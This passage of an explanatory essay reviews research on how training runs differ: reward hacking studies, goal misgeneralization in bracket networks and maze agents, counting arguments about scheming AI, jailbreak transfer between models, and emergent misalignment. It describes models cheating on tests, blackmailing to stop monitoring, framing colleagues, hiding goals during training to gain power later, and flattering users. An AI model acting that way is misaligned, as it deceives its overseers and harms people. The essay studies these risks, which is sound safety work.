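Asking each model more questions reduces the error from sampling tasks but not the error from differences between training runs. Suppose models cheat on half of all tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. If a researcher trains five models and gives each 200 tasks, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true average) of 1.6 points. The correct figure is 4.7. Giving each model 2,000 tasks would lower it only to 4.5, while training 50 models and giving each 20 tasks, also 1,000 answers in total, would lower it to 2.1.

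Jose and Stastny (2026) dealt with this problem in *Shallow Beliefs*, a study of reward hacking. Earlier researchers had found that a language model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may start to behave badly in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable can prevent this, perhaps because the model then has less reason to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a developer could get the same benefit by teaching the model beforehand that cheating is acceptable.

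Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Finally, they measured misbehaviour in simulated conversations and in two invented workplaces, where the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

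The documents made the model describe cheating more favourably, but it behaved worse than a model trained without them. The error bars in the main chart are based on all the evaluation samples pooled across runs. Jose and Stastny note that this can understate the variation between runs, so they repeated the analysis with one score per run. The five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher means worse behaviour, and the four with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

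If the documents had made no difference, every set of four scores would have been equally likely to belong to the four runs that used them. There are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine, and only one picks the four highest scores, so the probability of a result this extreme is 1/126, or 0.008. This is the lowest value the test can produce with nine runs, however many questions each model answers, so reducing it would require more runs. When the researchers left out the blackmail scenario, the probability rose to 0.016, or two arrangements out of 126.

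A few runs can be enough to show that two procedures differ on average, if the difference is large. They reveal much less about what else a procedure might produce. For example, an outcome that occurs in half of all runs would be absent from about 6% of groups of four runs.

Repeated runs show the effect of chance only in the stages of training that were repeated. Jose and Stastny seem to have fine-tuned one model on the documents and started all four runs with documents from it. If so, their test accounts for chance in the reinforcement learning but not in the earlier fine-tuning, and a second model fine-tuned on the same documents with a new seed might have behaved differently.

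## Whether runs differ in their goals or only in their skill

Scores can show how much identically trained models differ without showing whether they differ in goals or only in skill. Suppose one warehouse robot fetches the parcel in 95% of unfamiliar layouts and its twin does so in only 40%. The twin may be clumsy and get stuck behind shelves, or it may move just as well but go to the wrong place. Only the second case supports the argument that training sets goals imprecisely. The remedies probably differ too. More training or a larger network should help a clumsy robot, but might improve the other robot's navigation without correcting its goal.

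### Groups of runs that differ in skill

Runs can fall into two distinct groups without having different goals. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, one group of runs did well and another did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. One-layer networks never managed 40 digits, although they were perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

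Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open language model. They made 80 copies, gave each new random weights in its last layers, and trained it further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a version three times as large, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher.

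These runs differ in what they can do, and the difference shrinks as the models get larger. For McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, a score of zero suggested that the model was consistently following a wrong rule, but a Qwen copy could score zero just by failing to give a valid answer.

A study of image networks is harder to interpret. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues fine-tuned networks to decide whether two objects in a picture were the same or different. They took the best network trained on random squiggles and tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. With four of five seeds it got nearly everything right, but with the fifth it did much worse on all three. A network of another design, trained on handwritten characters, did much worse with two of its five seeds.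 All the runs of each network started from the same pre-trained weights, so they differed only in how the training pictures were randomly grouped and ordered.

Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the order of the examples affects whether a network discovers the general solution. That sounds like a difference in skill, and the bad runs did worse on every unfamiliar test, as less skilled networks would, but the researchers did not work out what rule those runs had learned. The evidence is also limited, because only these two of the eight combinations of network and training pictures they tried showed the gap on all three tests. One bad run in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

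Low accuracy can also hide a skill that a network has. One of their networks, trained on photographs, correctly judged only 68% of pairs of handwritten characters as "same" or "different", when guessing would get 50%. But when comparing a random "same" pair with a random "different" pair, it scored the "same" pair higher 93% of the time. It could tell the two kinds of pair apart fairly well, but its cutoff between them was in the wrong place.

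### Worse on one test and better on another

According to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, the BERT models that mostly avoided the word-overlap shortcut tended to do worse than the models that ignored sentence structure on a different trap, in which the second sentence is a complete clause of the first. For example, "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left" does not entail "The doctor slept". A model has to recognise clauses before it can make this mistake. These results don't fit a simple difference in skill, because we would expect a less skilled group to do worse on most tests.

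Extra training didn't always move a model from one group to the other. On a related task, spotting duplicate questions, some models near the boundary moved towards the better group with more fine-tuning, but those well inside the shortcut group moved further into it. The two groups of BERT models also differed somewhat on the ordinary test, so skill may explain part of the gap, but it can't easily explain why the ranking reverses.

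### Counting brackets or nesting them

Researchers can separate rules from skill more cleanly by building a task in which two rules both fit all the training data exactly. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with strings of brackets. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to label each string true or false.

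Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols, the two rules are:

- Counting: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The counting rule and the nesting rule both accept `(())` and reject `((()`, so such strings give a network no evidence of which rule its designers intended. The rules disagree about `())(`, which has two brackets of each kind but whose third symbol closes a bracket that was never open. The training data contained no strings on which the rules disagree. After training, every network labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. They counted the nesting rule's answers as correct, so a network that always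 counts scores 0% and one that always checks nesting scores 100%. This scoring is only a convention, because nothing in the training data makes nesting the right rule, so a low score doesn't indicate low skill.

There were 90 networks of each depth:

| Layers | Scored exactly 0% (counting) | Judged by the first symbol | Scored at least 90% (close to nesting) | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
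| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

Li and colleagues describe rule-following as falling into distinct categories, and a map of the networks' answers does show clusters, though without sharp boundaries. Of the 90 three-layer networks, 20 scored below 10%, 13 scored at least 90%, and the other 57 scored in between. Only three of the 270 networks followed the nesting rule on every test string.

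The 18 networks in the third column accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This is surprising because the rule doesn't fit the training data, where it would get half of the false strings wrong, and these networks did not use it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they had seen. So a network might follow a rule on unfamiliar inputs that doesn't fit its training data.

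Each combination of settings had 15 runs, from five sets of starting weights and three data orders. These two sources of chance mattered about equally. Changing either one often moved a network's score by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. The effect of chance depended on the settings. One important setting was weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay learned to count, and all the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay leaned towards nesting. Three-layer networks could favour either rule. So whether every run learns the same rule, as in CoinRun, can depend on choices unrelated to the data.

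Skill still explains some of the differences. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and deeper networks usually took longer to settle on nesting than on counting. A one-layer network may use the counting rule because it can't do anything harder. That explanation works less well for three-layer networks, since some learned nesting and others with identical settings did not.

### Finding the rule inside the model

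Li and colleagues also found that networks with different rules process even familiar strings differently. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much it draws on each earlier symbol. In some networks, a head distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% gave the nesting rule's answer for most of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that did so had no such head.

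The settings alone predicted a network's rule even better when the researchers had already seen other networks with the same settings. When they held back a whole combination of depth and weight decay, the settings did barely better than guessing. They scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the heads scored 0.73.

These heads do not always cause the behaviour they predict. Li and colleagues forced all the heads in a network to attend equally to every earlier symbol. Networks with one type of predictive head then followed the nesting rule less, as one would expect, but networks with another type followed it more. A developer could use such a head as a warning sign without understanding how the network works, but couldn't assume that removing it would remove the behaviour.

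The clearest test of the random seed's effect came from 79 larger networks that shared all their settings. They learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "Your cat does chase the birds that do sing" into "Does your cat chase the birds that do sing?" A network can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, because in the training sentences these are the same word. In "Your cat that doesn't bite does purr" they are different words, so moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does your cat that doesn't bite purr?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't your cat that bite does purr?"

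None of the 79 networks made errors on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues' figures imply that on unfamiliar sentences, about 53 favoured the main clause's verb and about 26 favoured the first verb. A head that picked out the main clause's verb again predicted a preference for that verb, though less strongly. About 76% of the networks with such a head favoured that verb, compared with about 40% of those without one.

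So chance alone can lead equally accurate networks to learn different rules. As with the BERT models, "goal" would be the wrong word for these rules, because the networks give an answer and stop.

### A line or a gem

An agent in a maze, by contrast, takes a series of steps. If it keeps reaching the same object from different starting points, it makes more sense to say that it is pursuing that object. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line and found that they usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) ran the most direct test of whether a new seed can change an agent's goal. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, they retrained such agents many times and measured the agents' choices separately from their skill.

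Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original experiment. The program shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may have come from agents that couldn't see the line. They therefore built a smaller, five-by-five maze with no dead ends and objects always large enough to see. This also cut training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000.

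They tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes. They measured skill by the average number of steps the agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident, and in a test with an invisible second object this happened about 20% of the time, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

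The first 100 agents differed only in their seed, which set both their starting weights and the mazes they trained in. When choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several equally skilled agents showed no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it and others still preferred the gem, mostly with no loss of skill. When the line was blue, the agents went for the gem and some became less skilled.

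### What the agents could see

Surprisingly, changing the colour of the line makes agents appear to choose by shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how computers store pictures. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and training favours neither.

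Suppose an agent relies on the red channel. A green line contains no red, so on a black background the agent can't see it and goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can see both objects equally well, and presumably chooses the line for its familiar shape. The first agent seems to care about colour and the second about shape, but they may originally have differed only in which channel they learned to use.

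The original mazes had textured backgrounds with unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which may be why the red and green lines gave such different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the two lines gave much more similar results. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference.

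If this explanation is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one probably rely on the green channel, so they should also choose a yellow gem over a red line. They generally did, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also report a result that doesn't fit at all, and that they could not explain. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the agents could detect it through only one color channel. They expected these agents to behave alike, but the agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. This may be because no target in training contained any green, so nothing in training determined how an agent would react to the yellow line, which contains green.

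If the channel explanation is right, some of these agents may differ in what they can see but not in their goals. An agent that walks past a green line because it can't see it may be looking for the same thing as the other agents. This would still be a failure for a company that wanted its robot to go to lines, but the fault would lie in the robot's perception.

But poor vision can't explain every choice. On a black background, a yellow gem is visible in every channel that a red line is, so an agent that can see the line can also see the gem. One of the black-background agents, Agent-8894 (the number is its seed), preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned about both colour and shape and gave more weight to shape. This looks more like a difference in what the agent was pursuing than in what it could see.

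### One agent in 512

Some differences between seeds were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, which the agents could detect through any of the three colour channels, and then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another, Agent-2875, did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, so its problem was at least partly a lack of skill.

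Each test used 1,000 mazes, so Agent-439's preference can't be a fluke of the mazes chosen. But the researchers found it by searching a large set of results for anything unusual, which will usually turn up something. One case in 512 also gives only a rough idea of how common the behaviour is, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. And Agent-439 may have been relying on the blue channel, in which a white gem is visible but a yellow line isn't.

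The experiment used a toy environment. Real pictures rarely contain pure colours, so an agent trained on them would have less chance to depend on a single channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek accept this and add that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about colour or shape. The experiment shows that a new seed can change where a competent agent goes. It does not show how often this happens in larger systems, and the specific cause may not carry over to them.

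### Testing for a consistent preference

An agent that is pursuing something should choose consistently. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this on 108 agents that had learned to find objects of various colours and shapes in mazes. Each training maze contained only one object, so the agents had never had to choose between objects. The researchers then offered them 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts at each pair.

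They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of the agent choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores a and b:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object each agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right about 90% of the time.

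That is a good reason to speak of preferences, but it doesn't settle whether the agents have goals. An object's score might only measure how strongly the object triggers whatever the agent has learned to detect, and choices based on such a score would also be consistent. However, there is some evidence that the preferences last. When Brown and Young retrained agents to find a different object, the agents still tended to value the features of the first one.

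Shape generally mattered more than colour to these agents, so the attraction to colour that Langosco and colleagues found is not a general feature of agents trained in mazes. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much its preferences would change in another run. But their formula predicted the agents' preferences fairly well from their training histories alone, even for types of history that they had not used to fit it. That would be very unlikely if the seed had determined most of the agents' preferences.

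## Whether trained goals resemble random draws

Brown and Young could use an agent's training history to predict much of what it preferred, which would be hard if training selected goals at random. Yet a well-known argument in AI safety, called a counting argument, assumes something close to random selection. According to this argument, many goals would lead a system to behave well in training, and the developer intended very few of them, so training will probably produce an unintended one. The argument rests on reasoning about possible goals, not on experiments, but repeated training runs are one way to check it.

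### Counting the goals that fit

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a detailed version of this argument about schemers, which are models that do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as wanting the coins or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because any of these goals could give it the same reason to collect coins for now. So more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

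Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't fully accept it. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, because they don't arrange the parts at random. Similarly, training could reach a non-scheming goal even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, a ratio Carlsmith made up for illustration. If training favoured the other goals and each step could halve the number of goals remaining, 100 steps would cancel the scheming goals' numerical advantage, and a very large training run may take more than a million steps.

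The answer also depends on what one counts. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Bob lives in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If those are the only options, counting restaurants gives a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food last night. Counting cuisines gives 50%, but neither figure is much use if Bob loves Mexican food.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without some reason to think that training avoids them all, we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. Carlsmith admits that this version is "unprincipled and informal".

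### The same argument about addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything beyond their training examples. It describes a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 different functions fit all the examples. One of these functions picked at random would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but real networks learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

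Networks can represent the useless functions too. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but less than 53% of the test examples, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5% on the test, although many of the bad solutions had weights similar to that network's.

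Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, and they put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their example doesn't support so low a figure. It shows that training strongly favours rules that carry over to new cases, but a schemer's goal carries over too, since the schemer wants paperclips both during training and afterwards. The example doesn't show which of the goals that carry over a model will learn.

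The objection works better against the broader claim that training misses its target simply because many goals fit the data. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay gives the example of CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few levels largely corrected the agents' behaviour, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels.

### What "random" means

To get a probability from a count, one has to decide how likely each possibility is. A geometry puzzle called Bertrand's paradox shows how much this matters. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Here are three ways to draw one:

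- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord. The probability is 1/4.

Each of the three methods spreads probability evenly over something different, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. A "random goal" is also undefined until someone specifies how to draw it, because probability could be spread evenly over the goals that people can name, over all possible functions, or over all settings of a network's weights.

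Training adjusts weights, so counting weight settings seems the most natural choice, and it changes the result for addition. Suppose 20 binary digits determine which rule a program follows. If a simple rule needs only 5 of them, the other 15 can take any values, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce that rule. A complicated rule that needs all 20 has only one setting, so a random setting is 32,768 times as likely to produce the simple rule. Addition is much simpler than a rule that gets 992 problems right and gives arbitrary answers to the rest, so we should expect many more weight settings to produce addition. Some comments on Belrose and Pope's essay defend counting arguments in roughly this way.

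This keeps the counting argument from being absurd but makes it much harder to use. Applying it requires knowing how many weight settings lead to each goal, not just listing possible goals such as paperclips, staples and happiness. Nobody knows those numbers for a large model.

Carlsmith also discusses a hypothesis from Mingard and colleagues that training is roughly equivalent to drawing random starting weights until a draw performs as well as the trained network. If so, trained models are random draws, but the draws heavily favour some rules over others. Carlsmith notes that the differences among McCoy and colleagues' BERT models are compatible with this hypothesis, so they don't prove that early training sent each run in a different direction.

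### Sampling the real process

Each repeated training run is a draw from the distribution researchers care about, so they don't have to choose what to count. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) repeated training on Li and colleagues' bracket task, in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit the training data. They trained 100 networks with the same design and settings, using ten seeds and ten data orders. Most of the networks followed the counting rule, and some came close to the nesting rule. On a scale from 0% (pure counting) to 100% (pure nesting), the average score was 31%.

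Wang and Murfet then added training strings that both rules label the same way. One set contained strings like `(())))`, which are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so both still fitted the data, but all 100 retrained networks learned to count, with an average score of 0.4%. A different set of added strings raised the average to 49.7%. The same two rules were available each time, so someone who only counted rules would have predicted the same result for all three groups of networks.

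They chose the strings using a theory that measures the volume of weight settings around each solution. Consider all the settings near a solution whose loss is within some small distance of the best possible. Each time we halve that distance, the volume of these settings shrinks by a factor of 2^λ. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, is larger when the weights have to be set more precisely. If solutions A and B fit n training examples equally well, then, ignoring smaller terms:

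odds of A over B ≈ n^(λ_B − λ_A)

With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.1 in λ gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, while a difference of 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1. If training follows this formula, runs with different seeds should split between two rules only when the rules have very similar values of λ. Otherwise nearly every run should learn the same rule, as happened in CoinRun.

The evidence for this theory is encouraging but mixed. The strings that eliminated nesting raised λ for networks that used the nesting rule and left it almost unchanged for those that counted. The other set was supposed to raise λ for counting, but it lowered λ for both kinds of network, and more for nesting. It therefore had the intended effect, but not in the way Wang and Murfet had planned. The formula also describes an ideal statistical learner, and they acknowledge that ordinary training may not behave like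 one.

### Two yardsticks for spread

Whether the spread between runs is wide or narrow depends on what we compare it with, such as the range of conceivable outcomes. Li and colleagues tested their 270 bracket networks on 1,000 unfamiliar strings. A network could label these true or false in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. If it labelled them at random, it would score about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. But 66 of the networks labelled every string true, and smaller groups clustered around nesting and the first-symbol rule.

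Even this rough clustering rules out a uniform draw from the possible labellings. But that is only weak evidence against counting arguments, because few people who make them would expect a network to label strings at random.

The other yardstick is the designer's tolerance, which is how far a result can be from the intended one before it causes trouble. A saw that cuts to within a millimetre is precise enough for table legs but not for watch parts. Suppose the designer of the bracket networks wanted the nesting rule. If errors on a tenth of the unfamiliar strings were acceptable, 28 of the 270 networks would do. If no errors were acceptable, only three would. (These networks differed in design and settings as well as seed, so the figures aren't success rates for any one procedure.)

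The same runs can look precise by one yardstick and imprecise by the other. Picking one labelling out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 1,000 bits of information. If half the runs of some procedure learned to count and half learned to check nesting, the procedure would have fixed 999 of those bits and left one to chance. The spread would be tiny compared with the range of conceivable labellings, but a designer who needed the nesting rule would get the wrong network half the time.

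These experiments count against the idea that training picks uniformly from everything that fits the data. They also count against the idea that training hits its target exactly, since the random seed can determine which cluster a network ends up in. Whether that matters depends on how much variation is acceptable. Many users could accept the small differences between Jordan's image classifiers, but few could accept the range that McCoy and colleagues found on swapped sentences. People disagree about how much variation is acceptable in an AI system's goals, and training more copies can't settle that disagreement.

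### Differences that nobody measured

Both yardsticks apply only to the differences that researchers chose to measure. Li and colleagues picked strings to distinguish two rules they already had in mind, and networks that agreed on those strings might have disagreed on others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, for example, looked much more alike with some pairs of objects than with others.

Networks can also differ much more on the inside than in their answers. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes small networks that started from 40 different sets of weights and learned to predict closing brackets. Their attention patterns differed almost as much as random patterns would. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports one seed whose network matched the others' accuracy on brackets far apart but relied on attention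 in a different layer.

Differences like these may be harmless, since there are many ways to compute the same answer, but some could matter only in unfamiliar situations. When Li and colleagues evened out the attention in their networks, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed a lot. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A difference between two networks could therefore have little effect on ordinary tests and go unnoticed until the inputs changed.

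### Models that understand their training

A bracket network has no concept of a test, but a more capable model might know that it is in training and what its developers reward. If so, it could behave well whatever its goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that people often justify very different predictions about what powerful AI systems will want with the same argument, that a model with those motivations would do well in reinforcement learning.

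Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motivation that could each produce nearly the best possible behaviour in training. Models in the first family would want the reward, or the influence that comes from doing well enough for the developer to use them. Schemers, the second family, would want that influence as a means to something else. Models in the third would have a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn a high reward. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives flattering the user as an example of behaviour that such a motive might produce.

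This is a serious problem for anyone who compares behaviour to measure how much goals vary. Imagine ten warehouse robots, much more sophisticated than the earlier ones. One wants to deliver parcels. The other nine want nine different things, but they know that the company will retrain any robot that fails to deliver. All ten deliver every parcel, so the measured spread is zero, although nine have the wrong goal. Stress tests would help only if the robots didn't recognise them as tests. We can normally measure spread without knowing the intended outcome, but here comparing behaviour doesn't even show us how much the goals vary.

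However, agreement between runs is not strong evidence that models are hiding their goals. Suppose runs would certainly agree if the models were hiding their goals, and would agree 80% of the time otherwise. Someone who started with a 1% estimate of the chance of hidden goals should raise it only to about 1.25% after seeing the runs agree. Treating disagreement as a sign of poor aim and agreement as a sign of concealment makes the theory impossible to test.

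The case for expecting such models therefore needs separate evidence. According to Carlsmith, a schemer must understand its situation, care about what happens after the training episode ends, and aim for reward as a way to gain power. Carlsmith expects at least some advanced systems to meet the first condition by default but is much less sure about the other two. Counting goals doesn't establish any of these conditions, because the counting argument rests on the assumption that scheming would be a good strategy. Carlsmith also thinks training may select against schemers because they have to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether it is time to stop cooperating.

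Belrose and Pope treat goals as descriptions of patterns of behaviour, so on their view two models with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. A researcher looking for hidden goals would have to create that situation. Højmark and colleagues did something similar when they changed what o3 believed about its grader. Their results are evidence that a model can adapt its behaviour to whatever it believes will earn reward, but not that it has a long-term goal of its own. Researchers would need to run the same kind of test on several separately trained models to find out whether hidden goals vary with the seed.

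## How much large language models vary between runs

Training several copies of a chatbot costs far more than training several copies of a bracket network. A chatbot goes through pre-training, fine-tuning and usually reinforcement learning, and chance affects each stage. Most of the evidence on language models therefore comes from small ones trained from scratch, or from larger ones for which researchers repeated a single late stage.

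### Repeating pre-training

McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT models all started from the same pre-trained weights. In 2021, other researchers released MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models pre-trained with different seeds, which made it easier to study how chance affects pre-training. But these models are all the same size, and BERT fills in missing words rather than writing text from left to right as chatbots do.

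The models in PolyPythias, the collection Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare predictions, are closer to current models in design, though not in size. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten models at each of five sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text. The ten models had different random seeds, which determined their starting weights and the order and grouping of the documents.

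The ten models of each size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the largest models, which had 410 million weights. The loss of both had jumped suddenly during training, so a developer watching it could have spotted them. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to extract information such as parts of speech from the models' internal activity, and these classifiers did about equally well whatever the seed.

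The models agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

On science questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on 25% of four-choice questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% and give different answers to more than a third. Models this small get many such questions wrong, and many of the disagreements may be close calls, like the borderline pictures in Jordan's tests. Agreement was higher early in training, with κ at about 0.7 around step 1,000, and then fell. This fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that models grow apart as they begin to use context.

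Scores for gender bias also varied widely between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues treated similar variation in BERT as a real difference between models. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that their own bias tests were too small or too poorly written to be reliable, but they did not check this, so the newer results neither confirm nor overturn the older ones.

### Which jailbreaks work

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and some users try to get round this by disguising the request, which is called a jailbreak. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much chance determines which jailbreaks work on a model. They started with 75 models, each with a billion weights, that other researchers had pre-trained on 25 different selections of text, using three seeds for each selection. They gave each model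 the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 finished models.

Each finished model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. A prompt's success rate is the share of its answers that were not refusals, and a model's success rates across all the prompts form a profile of its weak points. The table compares the profiles of pairs of models, with a correction for the noise from sampling only 20 answers per prompt. For the last column, Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and calculated those prompts' success rate on the other model as a percentage of their rate on the first.

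| What the two models share | Correlation between profiles | Relative success of the best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Only the pre-training text | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

Repeating the safety training made almost no difference to which prompts worked, but repeating the pre-training clearly did. Changing the text as well added little. The order of the three rows was the same for all 25 selections of text. The gap between the first two rows also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and when Chang and colleagues used a different set of safety examples.

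They also repeated one pre-training run with its original seed on different hardware. The new models resembled the original only slightly more than models with a new seed did. Reusing the seed is therefore not enough to reproduce a pre-trained network, and models that share a pre-training run seem to agree because they started from the same one. Small differences in hardware and software apparently grow during pre-training, as they do in image classifiers.

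An attacker who finds prompts that work well on one model can expect them to work nearly as well on another, but a developer who looks for a model's worst weakness will often find a different one after retraining. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, each of which can disguise many different requests. The best template for one model was also the best for a second model 67% of the time if the two shared a pre-training run, but 27% if they shared only the training text.

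Some templates work against every model, and some requests are hard for every model to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed these general effects, the difference in correlation between the first two kinds of pair grew from 0.210 to 0.525 on template-based prompts. Chance in pre-training therefore seems to affect mainly which requests succeed with which templates.

The overall rate at which models fail to refuse depends more on the text. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in this rate to the choice of text, 32% to the pre-training run and 19% to the order of the safety examples. The margins of error are wide, and the share for text could be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

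These models are small, and one that doesn't refuse to help with a crime may still not help competently. But developers deliberately train models to refuse, and most of the seed's effect here came from a training stage that experiments on large models almost never repeat.

### Training on bad code

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. On unrelated questions, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The training examples did not specify how to answer such questions, so one might expect the outcome to depend heavily on the random seed.

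Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this on GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each. Each finished model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Given a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

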